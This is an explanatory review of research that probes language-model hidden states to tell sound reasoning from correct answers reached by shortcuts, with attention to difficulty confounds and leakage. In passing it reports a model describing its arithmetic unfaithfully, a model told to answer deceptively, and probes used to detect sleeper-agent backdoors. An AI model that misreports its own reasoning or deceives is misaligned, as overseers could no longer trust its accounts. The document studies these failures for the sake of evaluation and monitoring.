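# Whether a model's internal representations can reveal sound and unsound reasoning

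## What unsound reasoning is, and how a model's internals are read

Unsound reasoning is reasoning that does not establish its conclusion, though it can still reach a correct answer. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2. This rule fails on most fractions, and checking only the answer to 16/64 would not reveal that.

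Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, raise the same problem. Such a model usually writes out some working before it answers a question. The working from one attempt is a trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. A correct answer may come from a procedure that works in general or from a cue that happened to agree with the right answer. The model may also have settled on the answer early and written the argument afterwards. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes while it writes.

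### Four properties that come apart

Four separate things can be true of an attempt, and studies often measure one of them and draw conclusions about another.

- The final answer is correct.
- The written steps are valid, meaning that each follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Valid steps from true premises that together establish the answer make sound reasoning.
- The written steps match the process that produced the answer. The usual word for this is faithfulness.
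- The internal procedure is correct for the whole stated class of problems. A process of this kind is a sound computation. A process that relies on a cue which only sometimes agrees with the correct answer is a shortcut.

Reducing fractions is enough to show that any three can hold while the fourth fails.

| Attempt | Correct answer | Valid steps | Trace matches process | Procedure works across the class |
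|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worksheet misprints 16/64 as 16/46; the model correctly reduces that to 8/23 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The class contains only 16/64, 166/664, 1666/6664 and so on; the model strikes out the 6s and writes that it did | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model divides top and bottom by 16 internally, but writes out four halvings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model always divides both numbers by the top one, which reduces 16/64 but not 6/8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
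| The class contains all fractions; the model strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and writes that it did | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model recalls 1/4 from memory and writes a textbook reduction | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Striking out the 6s usually gives the wrong answer for fractions in general, but it always works on 16/64, 166/664 and longer fractions with the same pattern. A claim that a model computes something soundly therefore means little without a stated class of problems.

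Papers draw these distinctions slightly differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) treats faithfulness and validity as separate targets, and calls a trace valid when each step is correct and the steps are consistent with each other and the conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful trace: the steps must matter causally, the conclusion must depend on them, they must disclose every critical causal factor, and they must meet the standards of correct reasoning. The last condition fits poorly with the others. The paper acknowledges that a model can reason incorrectly, and a trace that honestly records striking out the 6s describes the model's process accurately. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for faithfulness, tells its judges that a flawed trace can be faithful and that a trace can be unfaithful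 even if every step is correct.

Real models show most of these combinations. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60"). When asked how it got the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. They also describe silent correction, in which a trace gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and a later step uses the right value, 13, without mentioning the change. Models can still reach the correct answer despite such errors. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels traces step by step, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step did so. "Unfaithful" there means unfaithful to a supplied source text, so the figure concerns the quality of the written steps and doesn't show what happened inside the model. Some of those traces included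 a remembered fact that happened to be right, and others went wrong and then recovered.

These distinctions matter for training as well as evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model samples attempts at a problem, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest scoring rule checks only the final answer, so it rewards 16/64 = 1/4 however the model reached it. A process reward model is a second network that scores the written steps. Developers can train one on step labels such as those in PRM800K, a large collection of judgements on solutions to competition mathematics problems. A good process reward model would give a low score to cancelling the 6s, but it would still give full marks to a remembered answer with a textbook reduction attached, because the written steps are correct. Developers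 can catch that case by testing the model on many more fractions or by examining its internal representations.

### How a transformer writes a trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms what has arrived. Each adds its output to the running vector. With the normalisation steps left out, the update at layer ℓ is

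h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector h_ℓ is a token's hidden state at layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Generating a 500-token trace takes 500 passes through the model.

Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass cannot carry out a procedure whose length grows without limit. Nwadike and colleagues stress that writing helps, because the model can record a partial result as text and build on it in later passes. The text of a trace can therefore be part of the computation, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the text describes that computation. For example, a model may write "carry the 1" when its hidden states already determine the sum by another method.

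### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. The researcher leaves the language model's weights alone, runs it over many traces, saves the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and pairs it with a label y, for instance 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. A linear probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

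The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p works as an estimated probability that the label is 1. Training sets the weights w and the offset b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for each case labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for each case labelled 0. If a hidden state had only two entries, h = (2, −1), and training gave w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

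*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical probing method. For each layer, it trains a separate probe, a classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step. The probe predicts the step's arithmetic operation on grade-school word problems, and the number of brackets still open on a bracket-matching task. The paper trains each probe on 80% of the examples and tests it on the remaining 20%.

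The labels determine what such a classifier can learn. An answer key provides labels for correct answers, and human annotators can label valid steps. Labels for faithfulness require evidence about the reasoning process, such as whether the answer changes when a step is altered. If two properties always agree in the training set, the probe may learn either one. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a validity probe trained only on cases where validity and correctness agreed scored below 50% accuracy on invalid reasoning with a correct answer. A probe can also succeed because of its own flexibility. One common control is to train a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting this control alongside the main result and preferring the simplest probe that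 works.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose a probe gives three sound attempts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unsound attempts scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The attempt at 0.9 scores higher than both unsound ones, while those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher only than the one at 0.2. The sound attempt therefore ranks higher in 4 of the 6 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.67. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

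AUROC measures only ranking. Anyone who acts on a probe's scores must also choose a cut-off, and a probe with a high AUROC can still have a high error rate at that cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores above would reject one of the three sound attempts and accept one of the two unsound ones. Accepting an unsound case as sound is called a false acceptance.

### Features, circuits and interventions

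Researchers use probes to look for a property they have named in advance, and other methods to try to find out which properties the model represents and how it computes with them.

Single entries of a hidden state h are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead represents h using a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of feature directions weighted by z. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ·Σ|z_i|, a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then name each feature by inspecting the texts on which it is most active. In their survey, Barez and colleagues advise treating the result as one valid approximation, since another training run can produce a different set of features that rebuilds the hidden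 states equally well.

A transcoder applies the same idea to the transformation an MLP layer performs. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using sparse features, so it can serve as a more readable substitute for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Researchers use these transcoders to build attribution graphs, which estimate how features influenced one another and the model's output for a particular input.

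A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated patterns, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. At each position, one attention head records the token just before it. At the second B, a later head finds the position where B was recorded as the previous token. That position holds C, so the head raises the score of C as the next token. Researchers test a circuit by removing it, which should damage the behaviour, and by overwriting everything outside it, which should leave the behaviour intact. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly; according to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

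Activation patching is the basic tool for such tests. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an internal value, and uses it to replace the corresponding value in a run on another input. For example, a researcher might save a hidden state from 36 + 59 and insert it into a run on 36 + 52. If the output moves from 88 towards 95, the inserted state carried something the answer depends on. Researchers measure the effect by the change in an output score, such as the gap between the model's scores for 95 and 88.

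Steering changes a model's hidden states while it generates text. The simplest form replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction may be a probe's weight vector or the difference between average hidden states in two kinds of text. Researchers have found directions that make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. A consistent change in behaviour is evidence that the direction can influence that behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain it, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a path the model does not normally use.

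### Present, readable and used

Information in a hidden state can be present, readable or used, and each claim needs its own evidence. Information is present if some function, however complicated, could recover it from the state. It is readable if a specified kind of probe recovers it on new data. It is used if changing it changes what the model goes on to do.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different inputs almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random starting weights and finitely many training steps, and deliberate choices such as coarse rounding can break the result. The paper also found no two inputs with the same hidden state in billions of comparisons across six models. The last hidden state thus identifies the entire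 text before it. Given the premises, the text of a trace determines whether its steps are valid, so this information is present in principle in every hidden state at the end of a trace. The theorem also covers untrained networks, so the presence of this information does not show that a model has checked anything.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had reached a related conclusion about BERT, an earlier language model. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and under a mild assumption BERT's hidden states lose none. They concluded that anyone measuring information should use the strongest probe available. The survey's preference for simple probes addresses a different question, which is how much work remains for the probe to do. Pimentel and colleagues also call for a formal definition of ease of extraction.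 The same argument shows why it is useful to compare a probe with a text baseline, a predictor that sees only the visible text. Hidden states cannot contain more information about validity than the full text does, but they can make that information easier to extract. If a probe fails to beat a good text baseline, there is little reason to think they do.

A probe may find information in a model's internals that never reaches its output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer, from the same forward pass, on questions about which of two things causes the other. In some cases, the hidden states encode the direction of causation but the answer does not express it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that early work largely took for granted that a model uses the information a probe finds.

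Direct tests have often found that a model may not use the information a probe recovers from it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on tasks that did or did not require a given linguistic property, and probes recovered the property about equally well either way. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), probes found a relation between noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that only a few locations held it in a form that affected the output. How much the recovered information affects the output also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered relations between broader and narrower concepts from four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions it identified only weakly controlled the model's word predictions.

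In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to answer True or False deceptively about factual statements, and took an existing linear probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weight vector and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for True over False responded to them. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures (drawn from longer lists) flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

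Some of that contrast follows from the design, because the team selected the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output. The margin also narrowed when the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with 12% of answers flipping for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Shared features still flipped more answers in every repeat. The finding that a probe can rely heavily on features with little effect on the answer does not depend on the exact margin, but it comes from one model and one probe.

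If an intervention removes a direction and the model's answer changes, the model was probably using something in that direction. An unchanged answer doesn't rule that out, because networks often hold the same information in several places and another path can take over.

Some applications, such as a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, don't need evidence that the model uses the detected information. The survey describes simple linear detectors for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The detectors picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. This was a favourable case, because the planted behaviour separated the hidden states so widely that many different directions would have worked.

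## Probes that predict whether an answer will be correct

Correctness is the easiest property of a reasoning attempt to label, because labeling it only requires comparing the final answer with an answer key. Researchers have trained probes to predict correctness at many points, from before the model writes anything to when it states an answer. These probes often rank correct answers well above wrong ones, but their training labels don't describe how the model reached its answer.

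### Building a correctness probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and save its traces.
2. Label each trace 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. For a point partway through a trace, use the answer the model has just stated, or interrupt the model there and make it answer.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the end of the question or the last token of an answer, and save the hidden state at that point.
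4. Fit a probe to the hidden states and labels. If most answers are correct, give the wrong ones more weight in the loss, so that the probe can't do well by calling everything correct.
5. Test the probe on new questions and compare it with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the more common label.

The split in step 5 has to keep all traces for a question in the same set. If one trace is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the question. Sampling several traces per question is still useful because it allows within-question comparisons later. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) sampled four traces for nearly all of its 35,854 problems, at each of two model scales.

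Choosing the layer by its test score would also inflate the result. To avoid this, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, search over layers and the last few tokens of the prompt by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts, train the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. A low score reveals little about the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, probe for the correct option on multiple-choice questions before the model answers. They point out that a score near the baseline means only that this probe failed to recover the answer at that token and under that prompt.

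### Reading the correctness of intermediate answers

Reasoning models write long traces in which they often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these restarts to get several labelled examples from each trace. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each chunk that had one and compare it with the true answer. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk.

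The study covered six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Five were "distilled" models trained on traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder competition) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles), with at most 1,000 training questions from each. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 1,000 training questions yielded 6,259 chunks and 491 test questions yielded 3,380. The team held back 20% of the training chunks to choose the probe's settings. Many of the probes chosen this way were linear.

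For that model, AUROC varied with the training and test data as follows:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. They did worst on the logic puzzles, where even a probe trained on KnowLogic scored only 0.67. Results were less consistent for other models. With QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.55 on GSM8K, barely better than chance. The paper highlights a score above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, but that test set held only 104 chunks from 25 questions.

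Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. This error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 on the probes' own datasets, but it often rose on new datasets. For example, the error of the MATH probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME.

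A probe can have a low calibration error and still miss most mistakes. If it gave every answer the same score, equal to the overall success rate, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 83%, but its precision, recall and F1 score imply that it classified more than 90% of wrong answers as correct.

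Some of the signal appears before the model states an answer. On MATH, a probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B predicted the correctness of the coming answer with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% at halfway and 79% at best. About 77% of the training chunks had correct answers, so always guessing "correct" might do about as well, but AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model that was not trained on long traces, did much worse. The team suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal, although the probe on the Instruct model was trained on only one example per question.

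### Predicting success from the first few tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tests how early a probe can predict whether the final answer will be correct. David used 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. He cut each trace after a fixed number of tokens, pooled the last layer's hidden states over the last four tokens, and compressed the result to at most 128 numbers. He then trained a linear probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%. For Qwen3-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens. A baseline that used prefix length and the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

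Question difficulty could account for much of this. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe still scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so its score didn't depend only on telling the two halves apart. David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, when 566 of the 1,500 were still running. About 620 traces were marked incorrect in total, so many of those were probably unfinished, which makes it less certain what the probe predicted.

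The baseline also did not use the wording of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared how well hidden states and surface features predicted correctness 48 tokens into the trace. Hidden states did far better on a first set of questions, with an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.515, but in further tests surface features predicted about as well across questions.

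Lugoloobi and colleagues probed earlier, before the first token of the response. Their largest model was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort, and they labelled each mathematics question by whether the majority of five sampled answers was correct. From low to high effort, the share of questions labelled correct rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of a text baseline that used only word frequencies also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. One plausible reason is that with longer reasoning, the outcome depends more on what happens after the question. A small nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the lost signal may have been present in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read.

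### Detecting errors in single sums

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a much narrower task, adding three-digit numbers, in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They probed the model's hidden state at the equals sign for 800 sums, half answered correctly and half incorrectly, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. One of their detectors reads from this state both the first digit the model is about to write and the first digit of the correct sum, and flags an error if they differ. Another is a small network that predicts the error directly. In the late layers, most detectors were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

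The model may have partly computed the right sum and failed to write it, or the probe may have done the addition itself. At layer 5, probes could already read the individual digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but they recovered the correct sum well only in much later layers. This suggests that the probes weren't simply adding, but doesn't prove it, because digits that are easy to read from a hidden state may still be hard to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret the late layers as holding partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines.

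The detectors also worked on word problems. The team took addition-only problems from GSM8K, substituted new numbers and had the model write each step as an equation. New detectors, trained on 80% of the resulting 685 steps and tested on the rest, reached 80 to 90% accuracy in late layers. Detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85% on the word problems without further training. When the model wrote its working freely, the best detector reached 72%.

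These labels are closer to step validity than labels based on the final answer, because an incorrect equation such as 327 + 471 = 898 is itself an invalid step. But a model that correctly adds the wrong two quantities still gets the label "correct". The balanced test sets also make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Gemma gets only about 1% of these sums wrong, so a detector with 90% accuracy on both right and wrong sums would raise nearly ten false alarms for every real error.

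### Newer and larger models

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, trained a probe like Zhang's on Qwen3 1.7B. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 on competition mathematics, 0.71 on trivia questions and 0.69 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Their method, Gnosis, uses the last layer's hidden states across the whole response, together with the attention patterns, and reached 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80 on the same three tests.

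On gpt-oss-20b, Gnosis scored 0.85 on mathematics, 0.83 on trivia and 0.75 on MMLU-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the same answers from their text, scored 0.92, 0.74 and 0.78. Gemini did better on mathematics and MMLU-Pro, but Gnosis takes far less compute to run.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Its probes predict which multiple-choice option the model will finally choose, whether or not that option is correct. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, and only probes that pool hidden states over many tokens succeeded.

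The correctness probes show that hidden states contain information that predicts whether an answer will be correct, in several model families and at several points in a trace. That information may reflect sound reasoning, or only signs that a question is easy or has a familiar format. The probes are trained only to predict whether the answer is correct, so training does not favor sound reasoning over unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer. For example, a model can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, which is an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. Because that answer is labeled "correct", giving it a low score would increase the probe's loss.

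### Stopping once the answer is correct

This limitation matters less for early stopping, where the aim is only to avoid generating tokens that won't improve the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Qwen3-4B generated an average of 760 more tokens after its answer had stopped changing.

For each trace from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, Zhang and colleagues took the first intermediate answer that their probe scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers with similar token use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode correctness but fail to use it. The reduction in tokens doesn't establish this, because the probe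 learned from an answer key which hidden states tend to go with correct answers, and the model may have no such mapping.

In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) used probes to decide during generation when a model should stop reasoning. To make training labels, they cut reasoning traces at words such as "hmm" and "wait", forced the model to answer there and checked whether the answer was correct. They trained one probe per model on mathematics, for models up to QwQ-32B. The method reduced token use by 40 to 65% on GSM8K with equal or better accuracy, and by up to 70% on a commonsense test.

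LYNX sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to bound an error rate. The formula uses only the points where stopping would have given a correct answer, so a 90% setting ensures that the probe accepts about 90% of those points. This does not limit how many wrong exits the probe accepts, although the paper presents it as such a limit.

The share of tokens that can be saved depends heavily on the task. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a probe trained on MATH-500 saved 35% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond but only 6% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

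A probe that saves tokens compared with the full reasoning trace may still save no more than a simpler method would. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared a linear hidden-state probe on Qwen3-8B with giving every question the same token budget. Each method could lose at most 5% of questions, where a lost question is one the model got wrong after stopping early but would have answered correctly with its full reasoning. On MATH-500 the probe, with an AUROC of 0.69, saved 14.1% of tokens and the fixed budget 13.7%. On MMLU-Pro the probe saved 18.9% and the fixed budget 31.1%. A classifier that interrupted the model for provisional answers and used those answers and their probabilities saved 25.2% on MATH-500 and 26.0% on MMLU-Pro. Dong and colleagues tested only one simple probe on one model, and they note that a stronger method of reading hidden states may do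 better.

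## Difficulty, format and other cues that a probe can read instead

A probe can predict correct answers well without detecting anything about the reasoning behind them. Suppose a model attempts a large set of questions, half of them easy and half hard, and 90% of its attempts at the easy questions are correct but only 10% at the hard ones. A probe that scores every attempt at an easy question 1 and every attempt at a hard question 0 would predict correctness with 90% accuracy, using only difficulty.

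To find its AUROC, draw one correct and one incorrect attempt at random. The two halves are the same size, so 90% of correct attempts come from easy questions and 90% of incorrect attempts come from hard ones. The draw can turn out in four ways:

| Correct attempt from | Incorrect attempt from | Chance of this pair | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
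| Easy | Easy | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.045 |
| Hard | Hard | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.045 |
| Hard | Easy | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to an AUROC of 0.90. In a within-question comparison, both attempts have the same difficulty, so the probe ties every pair and its AUROC is 0.50. More generally, if the success rates are p on the easy half and 1 − p on the hard half, the probe's AUROC is p across questions and 0.50 within them.

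Within-question comparisons only make sense for probes that read some of the trace. All attempts at a question share the same hidden states before the model writes its first token, so a probe that reads those states gives every attempt the same score, whatever it has learned.

### How easily probes read difficulty

Linear probes can predict a problem's difficulty from a model's hidden states. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict human difficulty ratings. On problems from the AMC, a US mathematics competition, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was about 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a later study, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same hidden states to predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human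 difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. A probe trained to predict correctness could therefore rely on difficulty instead, since difficulty is related to correctness and easier to predict from the hidden states.

Difficulty can also stand in for other properties. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest to predict whether a model's correct answer to a competition problem would survive changes to the problem's wording or premises. The team trained probes on 497 other problems to predict how long one model would reason, and used this as a measure of difficulty. They then predicted that answers to easier problems would survive. This was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for a rule based on problem length and 18 for always giving the same prediction for each model. The AUROC was 0.88, but the team had looked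 at the same cases before choosing to link survival with easier problems rather than harder ones.

On 137 cases from the MATH dataset, AUROC fell to 0.35, which means that answers to harder problems tended to survive. The team tentatively attributes this to one damaging kind of rewrite that appeared more often on easy MATH problems. A probe that had learned difficulty instead of robustness would do well on the first set and worse than chance on the MATH cases.

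### What remains when the question is the same

Jan Kirin tested a correctness probe against difficulty in the November 2026 version of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning that it runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions are small logic puzzles in which the model must work out from a short list of facts and if-then rules whether a statement is true, is false or cannot be settled. Kirin sampled four attempts per question, read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and kept only attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

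On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758 and the baseline's was 0.515. The baseline is a weak comparison because it used only the model's confidence in the tokens it had written and no information about the question. Prompt length and proof depth (the number of rule applications a question needs) alone gave an AUROC of 0.686 on the same attempts.

Kirin then generated 1,164 more questions at the two greatest proof depths. This time the baseline combined token confidence with six properties of the question: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. Nobody would know the correct option for a new question, but Kirin included it because the hidden states already contained it. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval from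 −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the software happened to divide the questions for cross-validation.

Difficulty did not fully explain the probe's scores. Kirin compared 73 pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval 64 to 83%), while the baseline did so in 52%.

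Attempts at the same question still differ in pace, length and wording. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt stated its final answer before the correct one did. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs in which the correct attempt answered first. It may therefore have detected that the model was moving quickly towards an answer, rather than any particular mistake. Reasoning words such as "wait" are another possible cue, and they can also activate sparse features.

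Much of the signal was also in the visible text. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to read the prompt and the same 48 tokens, and it ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly. A simple classifier based on word and character frequencies ranked 75% correctly. Reading the signal from hidden states may still take little compute, but these results don't give much reason to think that hidden states add information missing from the text.

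The within-question result also comes from one task and one version of the model. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school mathematics and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of Ouro. Both intervals included 50%.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 784 factual questions, which covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts and 20% of those about later events. One baseline used the category label as a rough measure of each question's difficulty. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test folds.

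Llama 3.2 3B gave a different result. On balanced samples from two other sets of factual questions, its hidden states added 21 to 25 points to the strongest baseline. When Kazei moved the probe between datasets without retraining, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, so some of Llama's labels may be wrong. Still, Llama's hidden states seem to hold more than a rough estimate of difficulty. A difficulty baseline is therefore necessary for each model, because a result from one may not hold for another.

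### Leakage and faulty labels

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a probe during training, for example when attempts at the same question appear in both the training and test sets.

Kirin found this error in an earlier paper and in earlier versions of the same study. The code built several examples from each source item and then split them at random, so close relatives of test examples ended up in the training set. In a separate ranking task, 195 mathematics items had identification numbers that collided, which put related items on both sides of the split. A probe for ranking candidate answers picked a best candidate in 66.9% of groups on that split, compared with 62.7% on a split without those items. A stricter rule for tied scores accounts for less than one percentage point of the difference.

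Candidate order caused another error. Kirin trained a pairwise scorer on candidates in random order but always put the better one first in the test. The scorer had learned to favour the first candidate, which inflated its test result.

Earlier versions also described the correctness signal as "strictly pre-answer". They cut off each attempt at its final-answer line, but models often state a conclusion before that line. Kirin checked 1,557 attempts at the logic questions and found that in 56% of them, the text given to the probe already contained the correct conclusion. In those cases the probe could have been checking a stated answer. The newer tests therefore use only the first 32 to 96 tokens of each attempt, depending on the model and task, and exclude attempts where the model has already answered by that point.

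The cut was worse on grade-school mathematics, because it came at the final-answer line or the first appearance of the correct number, whichever was earlier. The amount of text the probe received therefore depended on whether the model had reached the correct number, which is almost the label itself. Many attempts were also labelled wrong only because they ran out of tokens, so a probe could score well by predicting which traces would be long. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of attempts counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the attempts that gave a readable answer were correct.

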